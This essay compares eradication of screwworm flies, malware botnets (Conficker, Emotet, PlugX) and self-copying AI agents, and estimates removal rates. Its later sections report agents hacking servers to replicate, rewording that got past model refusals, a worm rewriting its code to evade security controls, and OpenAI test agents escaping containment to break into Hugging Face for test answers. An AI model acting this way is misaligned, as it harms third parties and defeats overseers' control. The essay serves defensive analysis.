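Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, told Texas Public Radio for *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) that south Texas had been too hot and dry for the fly. Cases surged when the weather cooled. As in the 1970s, the weather made it hard to judge what the releases of sterile flies were achieving, and the lull in September could easily have been mistaken for their success.

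USDA classed 94 of the 191 cases as inactive, meaning that the animal had recovered or its carcass had been safely dealt with (USDA APHIS, 2026), but flies may still be in the area. Most of the known cases were in livestock and pets, which have owners to check them, and only two were in wild elk. The real number of infested animals is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher if many are deer. Traps had also caught wild flies seven times.

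The shortage of sterile flies helps explain why the outbreak has kept spreading, though not how it started. Factories in Panama and Mexico together produce about 200 million a week. That is enough to cover 1.3 million square kilometres at the density that worked on Curaçao in the 1950s, but at most about 175,000, a quarter of Texas, at the density that failed to prevent the Texas outbreak of 1972. In November USDA moved some of its releases from Texas to New Mexico and Arizona, and more cases then appeared in south Texas.

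A new sterile-fly factory at Moore Air Base in Texas is due to open in April 2027 but will take time to reach full production. Sandra Leyendecker, a regional director of the Texas Animal Health Commission, hopes for enough sterile flies by late 2027. Until then, the screwworm's spread depends heavily on how cold the winter is. Arizona's state veterinarian, Ryan Wolker, says it takes about three days below roughly 48°F (9°C) to kill the flies and maggots, and southern Arizona used to be warm enough for them to survive the winter. His deputy fears a population explosion if the fly reaches Florida or California, KJZZ reports in *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026).

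### What a permanent border costs

Bomford and O'Brien point out that managers who must keep killing newcomers at the edge of a cleared area never stop paying for control. Controlling the pest along that edge costs less than controlling it everywhere.

How good an exchange that is depends on the shape of the land. Suppose a cleared region is a square with sides of a kilometres. Keeping the pest out saves v dollars per square kilometre a year, and guarding the border costs b dollars per kilometre a year. If all four sides need guarding, the yearly gain is

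v × a² − 4 × b × a,

which is positive only if a is greater than 4b/v. Doubling the length of the sides doubles the cost of the border but quadruples the saving. This is why a barrier that absorbed most of the saving at Yathong, a reserve of about 204 square kilometres, could be a bargain in Panama. A few hundred kilometres of forest at one end protected everything from there to Canada, and the sea guarded the other sides for nothing.

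But the barrier has to hold every year. If it had a 3% chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 47% chance of lasting 25 years (0.97²⁵). A failure can also cost far more than a year's upkeep. The new Texas factory alone will cost an estimated $600 million, four-fifths of what the whole original eradication cost, before adjusting for inflation. After decades without the pest, a region may also be less prepared for a breach, with fewer ranchers who recognise the maggots and fewer factories that can make sterile flies.

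California had "eradicated" the oriental fruit fly 15 times by 1986, the extreme case of paying repeatedly for the same result. At least 14 of those campaigns did not remove it permanently, however thoroughly they killed the flies.

As with mice on a cleared island, the flies in each new outbreak may have been newcomers or descendants of undetected survivors, and we can't tell which from the number of campaigns. *Sterile Insect Technique for Suppressing and Eradicating Insect Population* (1998) lists undetected survivors among the main objections to claims that screwworm and the Mediterranean fruit fly have been eradicated.

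Removing the fruit fly 15 times may still have been cheaper than living with it, if each outbreak was small and crews caught it early. But that would justify continuing control, which California should have budgeted for as a permanent expense.

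## Conficker, Emotet and PlugX: removing malware from other people's computers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without the owners' consent. Infected machines that take instructions from the same source form a botnet. Nearly every infected machine belongs to someone other than the people trying to clean it, and the owner usually doesn't know the worm is there.

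Defenders could count the machines in the Conficker botnet but could not clean them. Police removed Emotet through the botnet's own update system, and they removed PlugX from thousands of computers with a command built into the malware.

### Taking over Conficker's addresses

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch, or update, that closed a security flaw in Windows. Four weeks later somebody released Conficker, which spread through that flaw to computers whose owners had not installed the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. By then a second version could also spread on USB drives and through weak passwords, so patched computers could be infected too. Most estimates of the number of infected computers were above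 five million, and one was 15 million.

Every day, each machine infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to regain control. Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated the list, so they knew each day's addresses in advance. Companies, universities and internet registries formed what became the Conficker Working Group and began registering or blocking every address before the author could use it.

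Conficker's author adapted by releasing a new version in early 2009. It generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than 100 national and other domains, and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries. It mostly succeeded, but the author still moved nearly a million machines to the new version. Conficker's author could watch the defenders and change the program on many machines at once, whereas each goat on Raoul Island had to learn for itself to avoid hunters. An AI-driven worm might be able to adapt this way without an author.

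The group directed the addresses it had registered to its own servers, an arrangement called a sinkhole. Infected machines kept contacting those addresses for instructions, and the sinkhole logged each contact. But the group could not simply reply with an order to delete the worm, because its author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered an address from taking control. Some members thought a skilled team could still take over the botnet with considerable effort.

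Detection was much easier than in most biological campaigns, because most machines infected with Conficker contacted the sinkhole about once a day. But finding an infected machine did not put the worm at risk, because somebody still had to persuade the owner to remove it.

The Conficker working group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines, and its biggest failure to be leaving those machines infected. Its chairman, Rodney Joffe, said the operation was "a complete success, but the patient died", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. Some members doubted that cleaning every machine had ever been realistic.

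### Six years of clean-up

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly people in 62 countries cleaned their machines. Conficker suits this purpose unusually well because its author had abandoned it. With most botnets, attackers keep infecting more machines, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of cleaning.

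The logs record internet addresses, not machines, and many providers regularly change their customers' addresses. A Dutch customer might keep the same one for months, while a German customer's typically changed every 24 hours. A week's count would make Germany look far more infected than it was. The sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, many times the number of infected machines. Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but it shows how fast a country's total is rising or falling. They left out India, where providers appeared to put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the counts fluctuated for months.

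In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The last column below shows how long a million infected machines would take to fall below one at that rate.

| Countries | Yearly decline | Years for a million machines to fall below one |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | about 23% | 53 |
| Median | 37% | 30 |
| Fastest | over 50% | less than 20 |

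These times resemble those for a weed's seed bank, though the projection is only rough, since old computers eventually break.

Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after the sinkhole began. That fits the median rate of decline, 37% a year, which would reduce six million machines at the end of 2010 to about 950,000 four years later. DomainTools reports that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still calling in regularly nearly seven years after the worm appeared, though a count of addresses isn't directly comparable with a count of machines.

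### What the national centres achieved

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up cleaning. A typical centre collected data on infected machines and passed it to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. It also offered removal tools on a website, and sometimes a telephone helpline. The study compared countries that had such centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, with the rest.

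The centres had no visible effect. Countries with centres were scattered among the others in how fast Conficker declined, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large. Only a handful of countries had centres, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit. But a large one, such as a doubling of the cleaning rate, should have been obvious.

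Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had been working on the right networks. In 2010, between 64% and 89% of the infected machines in these countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centres were meant to help. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also said that they had sent Conficker data to the providers. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer had an author giving it orders. If so, the centres failed because the providers were unwilling to act on good information. Staff in Germany said that much of the response came before the centre opened, which would also make its effect hard to see.

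Ignoring Conficker was a mistake, even though nobody controlled it, because a machine infected with an old worm is often vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the IP addresses in the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Some of that overlap comes from machines sharing or changing addresses, but a day-by-day comparison still found an overlap of 6%.

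Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their computers but soon caught the worm again. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from handing out a removal tool, so they had to send customers to various websites. Sending these customers more warnings of the same kind would probably achieve little, just as setting more traps does little to catch possums that never enter them.

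In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People with infected computers were therefore less likely than average to upgrade or replace them. Some of the infected machines, such as forgotten computers built into other equipment, may not have had a regular user.

Automatic updates avoid this problem because they don't depend on an owner reading a warning. At the peak, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with little, after adjusting for technological development. Users of unlicensed Windows often turned off updates for fear that Microsoft would disable their copies. This result is about infection rates, not cleanup speed, but it supports supplying security updates to unlicensed copies too.

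### Why cleaning without patching can fail

Removing a worm does not close the flaw that let it in. The Honeynet Project describes organisations that cleaned Conficker from their computers, restarted them and found them infected again. The project therefore produced both a tool that removed the worm and a "vaccination" tool that prevented infection.

The standard epidemic model for this situation divides machines into two groups, infected and vulnerable. A cleaned but unpatched machine goes back into the vulnerable group. Let i be the fraction of machines infected, and suppose that an infected machine would infect 0.5 others a day if all the others were vulnerable. Only a fraction 1 − i of them are, so it actually infects 0.5 × (1 − i). If owners clean 40% of the infected machines each day, the daily change in i is

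0.5 × i × (1 − i) − 0.4 × i.

New infections and cleanings balance when 0.5 × (1 − i) = 0.4, so the infection settles at i = 0.2, or 20% of machines. On a network of a million computers, owners would clean 80,000 machines every day and the worm would infect another 80,000, which is another case of Caughley's accidental harvest.

A single burst of extra effort doesn't help for long. If the owners cut the infection to 1% and then went back to cleaning 40% of infected machines a day, it would return to 10% in about a month, because each infected machine would find more vulnerable machines to infect, much as surviving goats find more food.

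Now suppose that owners patch a fraction p of all machines, so that the worm can't infect them. If the daily cleaning rate is c, the infection settles at

1 − p − c / 0.5,

or dies out if this is zero or less.

| Machines patched | Infected machines cleaned each day | Infection settles at |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 20% |
| none | 45% | 10% |
| none | 55% | zero |
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
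| 50% | 40% | zero |

Without patching, owners must clean more than 50% of infected machines a day to end the infection. If they clean 40% a day, patching more than 20% of all machines is enough to end it. Patching half ends it much sooner, with the number infected falling by at least 15% a day.

Cleaning alone also has to continue without a pause. At a cleaning rate of 55% a day, a million-machine network with 200,000 infections would need about seven months to get down to one. If the owners stopped when ten infected machines remained, the worm would be back to 200,000 in less than four weeks. Patched machines stay protected during a pause, although the worm can still spread among the rest. The safest course is to patch each machine while cleaning it, so that the worm can't reinfect it.

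One patch was not enough to stop Conficker, because the worm could also spread on USB drives. The Rendon Group describes people who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer, then reinstalled the worm when they plugged the drive back in. A company could reinfect its whole network this way.

The different versions of Conficker provide some evidence that continued spread was slowing the clean-up. A year after the worm appeared, the two earliest versions were still active at about six million IP addresses, and the number had levelled off. The version released in early 2009 had fallen from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 by early December. The Rendon Group lists ways that version could update machines already infected, but no way it could infect clean ones. If it couldn't infect clean machines, cleaning reduced its numbers permanently, while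 the earlier versions could replace what they lost. Other differences between the versions may also have contributed to the faster decline.

The model explains how reinfection can make cleaning fail, but the rates of 0.5 and 40% are only examples. Asghari and colleagues tried to fit epidemic models to the sinkhole data but abandoned them. The basic models assume constant rates, which may be reasonable for a few weeks but not for six years. One common version fitted fairly well but wrongly assumed that no machine was ever reinfected. For some countries, quite different combinations of spreading and cleaning rates fitted the data equally well, so the model could not show which combination produced the trend.

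### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet spread mainly through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. In January 2021 police from several countries seized its control servers. They used the botnet's update channel to send infected machines a replacement module. The module cut the machines off from the criminals and was set to remove Emotet on 25 April.

This solved the problem that the Conficker Working Group could not. Police did not need owners to read a warning or install anything, because the infected machines already accepted updates from the servers that police now controlled. Police could remove the malware from any machine that was online and still in contact with those servers.

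It also meant that police were running their software on other people's computers. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, many experts thought that Germany's federal police, the BKA, had at least pushed the limits of the law, though people generally regard the operation as a success.

Emotet returned in November 2021. The evidence points to a new release rather than surviving copies. Researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot, a different botnet, downloading and installing a new version of Emotet. The police module had removed Emotet but not other malware on the same computers, and Emotet had often installed TrickBot.

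A more thorough removal of Emotet's old copies would probably not have prevented its return, just as clearing an island of mice doesn't stop another from arriving by ship. After the copies running on victims' computers were removed, somebody still had what they needed to build new ones, and another botnet gave them thousands of machines to install them on.

### Deleting PlugX with its own command

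PlugX is a spying program that gives its operator remote control of a computer. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop the version that later spread around the world. That version is a worm that copies itself onto USB flash drives and from them to other computers.

Aimé and Meslay (2024), of the French security company Sekoia, describe in *Unplugging PlugX* how they took over one of its control servers in September 2023 by obtaining the server's disused internet address for $7. The server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second from infected machines. Over six months it received requests from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. As with Conficker, the larger number probably includes many machines more than once.

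Anyone else could have obtained the address for $7, which is why Aimé and Meslay warn that someone may still be able to take over an abandoned botnet. PlugX's encryption was also weak. Whoever held the address could send commands to the infected machines, which made the botnet more dangerous than Conficker but easier to clean.

The researchers found two ways to clean it:

- **The deletion command.** PlugX already contained a command to delete itself. One short reply from the server removed it from a computer, and the same reply worked for every machine. It did nothing to infected flash drives.
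- **A cleaning program.** The server could instead send a small program that cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time. SecurityWeek reports that this could also restore the user's files on the drive. But it meant running new software on other people's computers and rearranging their files, which Aimé and Meslay considered very intrusive.

Sekoia let governments decide whether to clean infected computers in their countries, because it did not want to do so around the world on its own authority. It built a website where officials could select networks in their country. Whenever an infected machine on a selected network contacted the server, the server sent the cleaning instruction. French authorities began the cleanup in July 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reports. By the end of the year, 34 countries had asked for data on their infected networks, 22 had shown interest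 in deleting the worm, and ten had done so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Most of the ten used the simpler deletion command.

In the United States, the FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. A court then issued nine warrants, beginning in August 2024, and the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Owners did not have to do anything, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to notify them. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, according to the heading of the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*.

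A machine's location therefore decided whether police could clean it, even though the same command worked on every infected machine. The BKA told heise online that it lacked the emergency powers to use the French method, although it had gone further against Emotet. Germany's information security agency can order providers to clean customers' machines only under strict conditions, for example when a threat affects critical infrastructure. It sent warnings through the providers instead, which heise online says leads to very low clean-up rates. The agency said few machines in Germany were still affected by January 2025, so these legal limits may not have mattered much.

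### The copies PlugX's removers couldn't reach

Sekoia's system sent 59,475 cleaning instructions to 5,539 addresses. That is nearly 11 per address, perhaps because many computers shared an address or because some were reinfected and contacted the system again. Even if these addresses don't overlap with the 4,258 American computers and networks, the two counts add up to only about a tenth of the addresses Sekoia had been seeing each day in early 2024. Since an address can represent several machines, this is only a rough measure of how much of the botnet was cleaned.

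Some infected machines never contacted the server. The worm was designed to spread on flash drives to computers that were not connected to the internet. On such a computer it could infect every drive that someone plugged in, but it could not receive the deletion command. Sekoia's logs didn't include these computers either, so nobody knew how many there were. Aimé and Meslay also knew of three other control servers, and a deletion command sent from one server would not reach machines that contacted another.

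Flash drives were the biggest reservoir that removers could not treat. The Hacker News reports Sekoia's warning that the worm can stay on an unplugged drive for a long time. It can then start again on the next machine, as a buried broomrape seed can wait years for a host. The cleaning program could treat a drive only if it was plugged into an infected, online computer at the right moment. The deletion command left even those drives infected, so opening a file from the same drive could reinfect a computer on the day police cleaned it.

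How long the servers keep sending instructions therefore matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody plugs in a particular infected drive. The chance that nobody had used it would still be 59% after five months (0.9⁵), about the length of the American operation, and about 8% after two years. While the servers are running, police can clean computers that these drives reinfect, as long as the computers are online and the police still have legal authority.

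Aimé and Meslay concluded that spreading by flash drive made the PlugX worm "nearly unstoppable". The last American warrant to delete it expired on 3 January 2025. If an infected flash drive had reinfected a computer the next day, the FBI would have needed a new warrant to delete the worm again.

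## Experiments with self-copying AI agents: how fast they spread

Defenders could eradicate a spreading population of AI agents only by removing copies faster than the agents made new ones. The only figures for how fast agents copy themselves come from laboratories. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said in May 2026 that as far as he knew nobody had released a self-copying agent in the wild, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

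To make a working copy, an agent has to find another machine, gain control of it, put the model weights there, and install and start the software that runs them. The machine also needs suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models. Otherwise the new copy has to use a model running somewhere else.

### Tests before 2026

At first researchers tested only parts of this process, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year, covered obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it there, but never combined these steps in one run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance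 of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, success on such component tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence that AI systems can replicate on their own as "Speculative". They had only two studies to assess, Pan's and RepliBench, and the results conflicted. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, and results have changed a great deal since then.

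An agent that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Claude agents with conflicting goals deployed such malware against one another in an Anthropic test, but that is different from agents copying themselves. In the experiments below, the agents spread because researchers told them to. Anyone else with the same software could give the same instruction, so defenders might have to deal with an outbreak even if no AI system ever tries to spread without being told to.

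### Copying to deliberately weak servers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, ran more than 1,000 trials for the study by Air and colleagues. In a typical trial, an agent ran in one isolated section of a GPU server, and a second section ran a web application with a deliberate weakness. The researchers told the agent to take control of the second section and set up a working AI model there. They counted a trial as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

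Some agents ran on open-weight Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, so these agents could copy themselves. Others ran on Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The percentages below exclude trials in which the agent refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights it tried to install | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
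|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 96% | 0% |
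| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 took control of these weak targets every time but almost always failed later, usually while moving the weights or getting the model to run. Nearly all the improvement over the next nine months came from installing the model more reliably. Refusals reduced the number of copies, but the researchers could sometimes get round them by describing the task differently. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of trials, and its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures.

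Some agents worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, instead of transferring the weights. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Deleting the copies on infected machines would therefore still leave the public weights as a reservoir from which agents could download new copies.

### Three copies in under three hours

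Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

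If every copy made another every 54 minutes, one copy would become more than 100 million in a day. Even if only a third of attempts succeeded, one copy would become about 2,200, and defenders would have to remove more than 99.9% of the copies each day to hold the number steady.

The chain shows how long an agent can take to make a copy when the target is already waiting, so neither figure is a forecast. The researchers told each copy where to find its next target, and each target had a suitable GPU and a weakness that was easy to exploit. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck in the real world, but they did not test this.

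A chain of three copies was also harder to achieve than one success suggests. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each stage used a different weakness, so later copies weren't necessarily less capable.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that was directed by an open-weight model and had to find its own targets. They released it 15 times, each time from one machine into an isolated network of 33 others. Those 33 were virtual machines set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and each had at least one planted weakness.

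After seven days, the worm had spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. The longest chains of copying reached seven generations, in two of the 15 runs. Because the worm could rewrite its own software, and therefore its own records, the researchers also checked directly which machines it was running on.

A single attempt to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but that did not protect the network for long, because the copies shared what they had found and when one failed, another could try a different approach. Once a copy had control, it installed a new copy 88% of the time.

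Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the agent access to public descriptions of these flaws while it was running, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A single patch closed Conficker's main route, but owners would have to patch continually and quickly against an agent that can use newly published flaws.

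The worm also changed its behaviour without evolving, by sometimes rewriting its own code to get round security controls. Evolution is possible too, at least for small language models. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested models that reproduce with mutations and found that selection improves them. It is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring, but copying the weights unchanged is much easier, as the Palisade trials showed.

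Most of the worm's copies were incomplete. On 28 of the 33 machines, which represented ones without GPUs, the worm installed its software but not the model, and sent its requests to a model elsewhere. The other five represented machines with GPUs, but even there the main runs relied on a shared pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers supplied, because they did not have enough hardware to give each run its own. In separate tests that started with the agent already in control of a GPU machine, full installation, including the model, succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The main runs therefore measure how fast the worm's software spreads when a model is always available to direct it.

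### The removal rate the experiment implies

Counting the starting machine, each run ended with about 21.4 copies. If the number had multiplied by the same factor L every day, then L⁷ = 21.4, so

L = 21.4^(1/7) ≈ 1.55.

Defenders would have to remove about 35% of the copies every day (1 − 1/1.55) to hold the number steady, and more than that to reduce it. Hunters must remove a similar proportion of feral goats, but over a year. Conficker declined by a median of 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day.

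As with goats, defenders who barely exceeded the threshold would take a long time to end the outbreak. If there were 10,000 copies and defenders removed 40% a day, they would need about four months to get below one copy. To do it in a week, they would have to remove about 83% a day.

These calculations assume steady multiplication, but Guan and colleagues describe roughly linear growth that slowed as the worm ran short of easy targets. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The table below reconstructs an average run by assuming that it added 3.3 copies a day until then.

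| Day | Copies at start | Copies at end | Daily removal that would hold the number steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 43% |
| 3 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 30% |
| 4 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 19% |
| 6 and 7 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 10% |

The rate was therefore much higher than the weekly average of 35% at the start, when there were few copies and plenty of machines to attack. Defenders would face similar conditions near the end of a clean-up if they removed copies without fixing the weaknesses. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can retake cleaned machines. A campaign that removed 35% a day might then stall with a few copies left, as the goat hunt did when the herd stopped shrinking at 58.

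The 77% is rough because it assumes growth was linear from the first hour. The shared GPUs may also have affected the shape of the curve, because each run could get answers to only about ten requests at once, however many copies it had. The first copy had this capacity to itself, but later copies may have had to wait. A real worm that started with one GPU would probably grow more slowly at first, but it could gain computing power as it spread.

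### What would make real growth slower or faster

The experiment made spreading easier than it would be in most companies. Every machine had a weakness, whereas a real network would also contain well-protected machines on which the agent could waste hours. Every machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. There was no antivirus software or active firewall to block an attack.

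The experiment ran without security software, which would have stopped some copies from starting, so its absence biases the estimate. Nobody removed copies either, but that does not bias the estimate, because the formula uses growth without removal.

Other features of the experiment also held the worm back. It had only 33 machines to infect, so its growth had to slow as it ran out of targets, which would take much longer on the internet. It used a fairly small model published in 2025, and most of its failed attempts to take control came from coding errors that better models should make less often. The researchers also did not let it use commercial AI services or cloud accounts that it might find on infected machines.

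The worm did not try to hide. Nobody was looking for it, so hiding would not have made it spread faster. In a real outbreak, hiding would lower the proportion of copies that defenders could find and remove each day, so they might fail to reach 35% even if the worm spread no faster.

We can't tell how far these differences offset one another. The table below shows how much the answer depends on them by changing the average growth rate in the experiment and leaving everything else the same.

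| Growth compared with the experiment | Time for copies to double | Daily removal that holds the number steady |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 16 days | 4% |
| Half | 3.2 days | 20% |
| Same | 1.6 days | 35% |
| Twice | 19 hours | 58% |
| Ten times | 4 hours | 99% |

Even at a tenth of the experiment's average rate, the number of copies would nearly quadruple every month. Slower growth would mainly help by giving defenders time to notice. Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Mandiant that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time, one copy would become about 80 at the experiment's average rate, but only one or two at a tenth of that rate.

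### Graphics processors as a limit on spread

Outside experts reacted cautiously to the Palisade study. O'Reilly told The Guardian that its test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", and that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less frightening. Qubit's Hungarian article *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026) reports that Michał Woźniak, another security specialist, saw no realistic danger yet to secured company networks because the researchers had planted the weaknesses.

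Their other objection was that AI models are too big to spread unnoticed. Conficker could travel on a USB drive, but the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. O'Reilly thought a company would easily notice such a transfer every time the agent infected a new machine. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins made a similar point and considered human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet.

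This objection is strong for an ordinary office network, where few people have reason to move 119 gigabytes. It is weaker for companies that work with AI, which routinely move that much data and own most of the suitable hardware. Air and colleagues found that the agents used several transfer methods, so defenders could not look for just one. Monitoring traffic between a company's own machines would also miss an agent that downloaded the weights from a public site. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided most large transfers by putting only its software on machines without GPUs.

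Those incomplete copies still need a model running somewhere, so GPUs remain a limit. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, high-end data-centre chips. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of servers exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs, and an agent would have to find ones that were also vulnerable. But Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself more reliably, needs only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

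The total number of GPUs does little to limit the worm's spread. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of which could each run the worm's model. If the number of copies grew 1.55-fold a day, one copy would become 100,000 in about 26 days, and those copies would occupy less than 1% of these chips. Scarce hardware would slow an outbreak mainly by making each new GPU harder to find. Most of these chips sit in data centres with professional staff, who could probably detect and remove copies faster than the home users who ignored warnings about Conficker.

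Smaller models could weaken this limit. In October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. In one experiment, Anthropic had run a small model across 15 TV boxes. Critics replied that the tests were simplified and did not show self-replication, and that the model in control ran elsewhere, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports. If Anthropic is right about small models, defenders would have to deal with many more machines, often belonging to people who never check them.

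### Whether a small population could die out

So far, fewer copies have meant faster growth per copy, because the survivors have more machines to attack. Cooperation could have the opposite effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, propose a model in which agents work together to break into new machines, so a larger group succeeds more often. In each round, a successful group adds κ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. If p(N) is the chance that a group of N agents succeeds, the population grows only when

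κ × p(N) > μ.

A small group of agents may fail this test while a large group of identical agents passes it. Ecologists call such a threshold in group size a strong Allee effect. It can occur in animals that depend on one another to survive or breed.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success but needs 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group lowers its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the group shrinks below a threshold of about 463 agents and grows above it. If defenders increased losses by a quarter, the agents would need a 25% chance of success, and the threshold would rise to about 2,900. Defenders would then not have to find every copy, because a population reduced below the threshold would shrink as long as they kept losses at that level.

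This would make eradication much easier, but nobody knows whether real agents behave this way. The threshold also depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. If each doubling lowered the chance of failure by about 4.7% instead of 2.4%, the original threshold would fall from 463 to 86. On the network built by Guan and colleagues, one copy was enough to start an outbreak, so defenders can't rely on small numbers dying out where targets are easy.

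Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to test larger and larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measure how success changes with group size. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

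## Finding and removing every copy of an AI agent

Nobody tried to remove the agents in those experiments while they were spreading. The closest thing to a real clean-up came in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which measured hacking skill.

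The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes agents using exposed passwords and access keys, running commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloading private code. Its account of the attack mentions no agent copying its own weights, so as far as anyone knows these agents were not a self-copying population. The incident therefore can't show whether defenders could eradicate one, but it does show how long a wealthy AI company took to notice what its own agents were doing and how much those agents left behind.

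### Where the model runs

How hard it is to reach every copy depends mainly on where the model runs. OpenAI's agents used models running on OpenAI's own systems. The program they put on Hugging Face's servers was a short script that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. A script like that does nothing new unless a model writes commands for it, so whoever runs the model can halt every agent that depends on it.

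Even so, OpenAI needed more than a week to find everything it had to switch off. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which the earlier search had missed because it was handling so little traffic. OpenAI was searching only its own systems and needed nobody's permission to do so.

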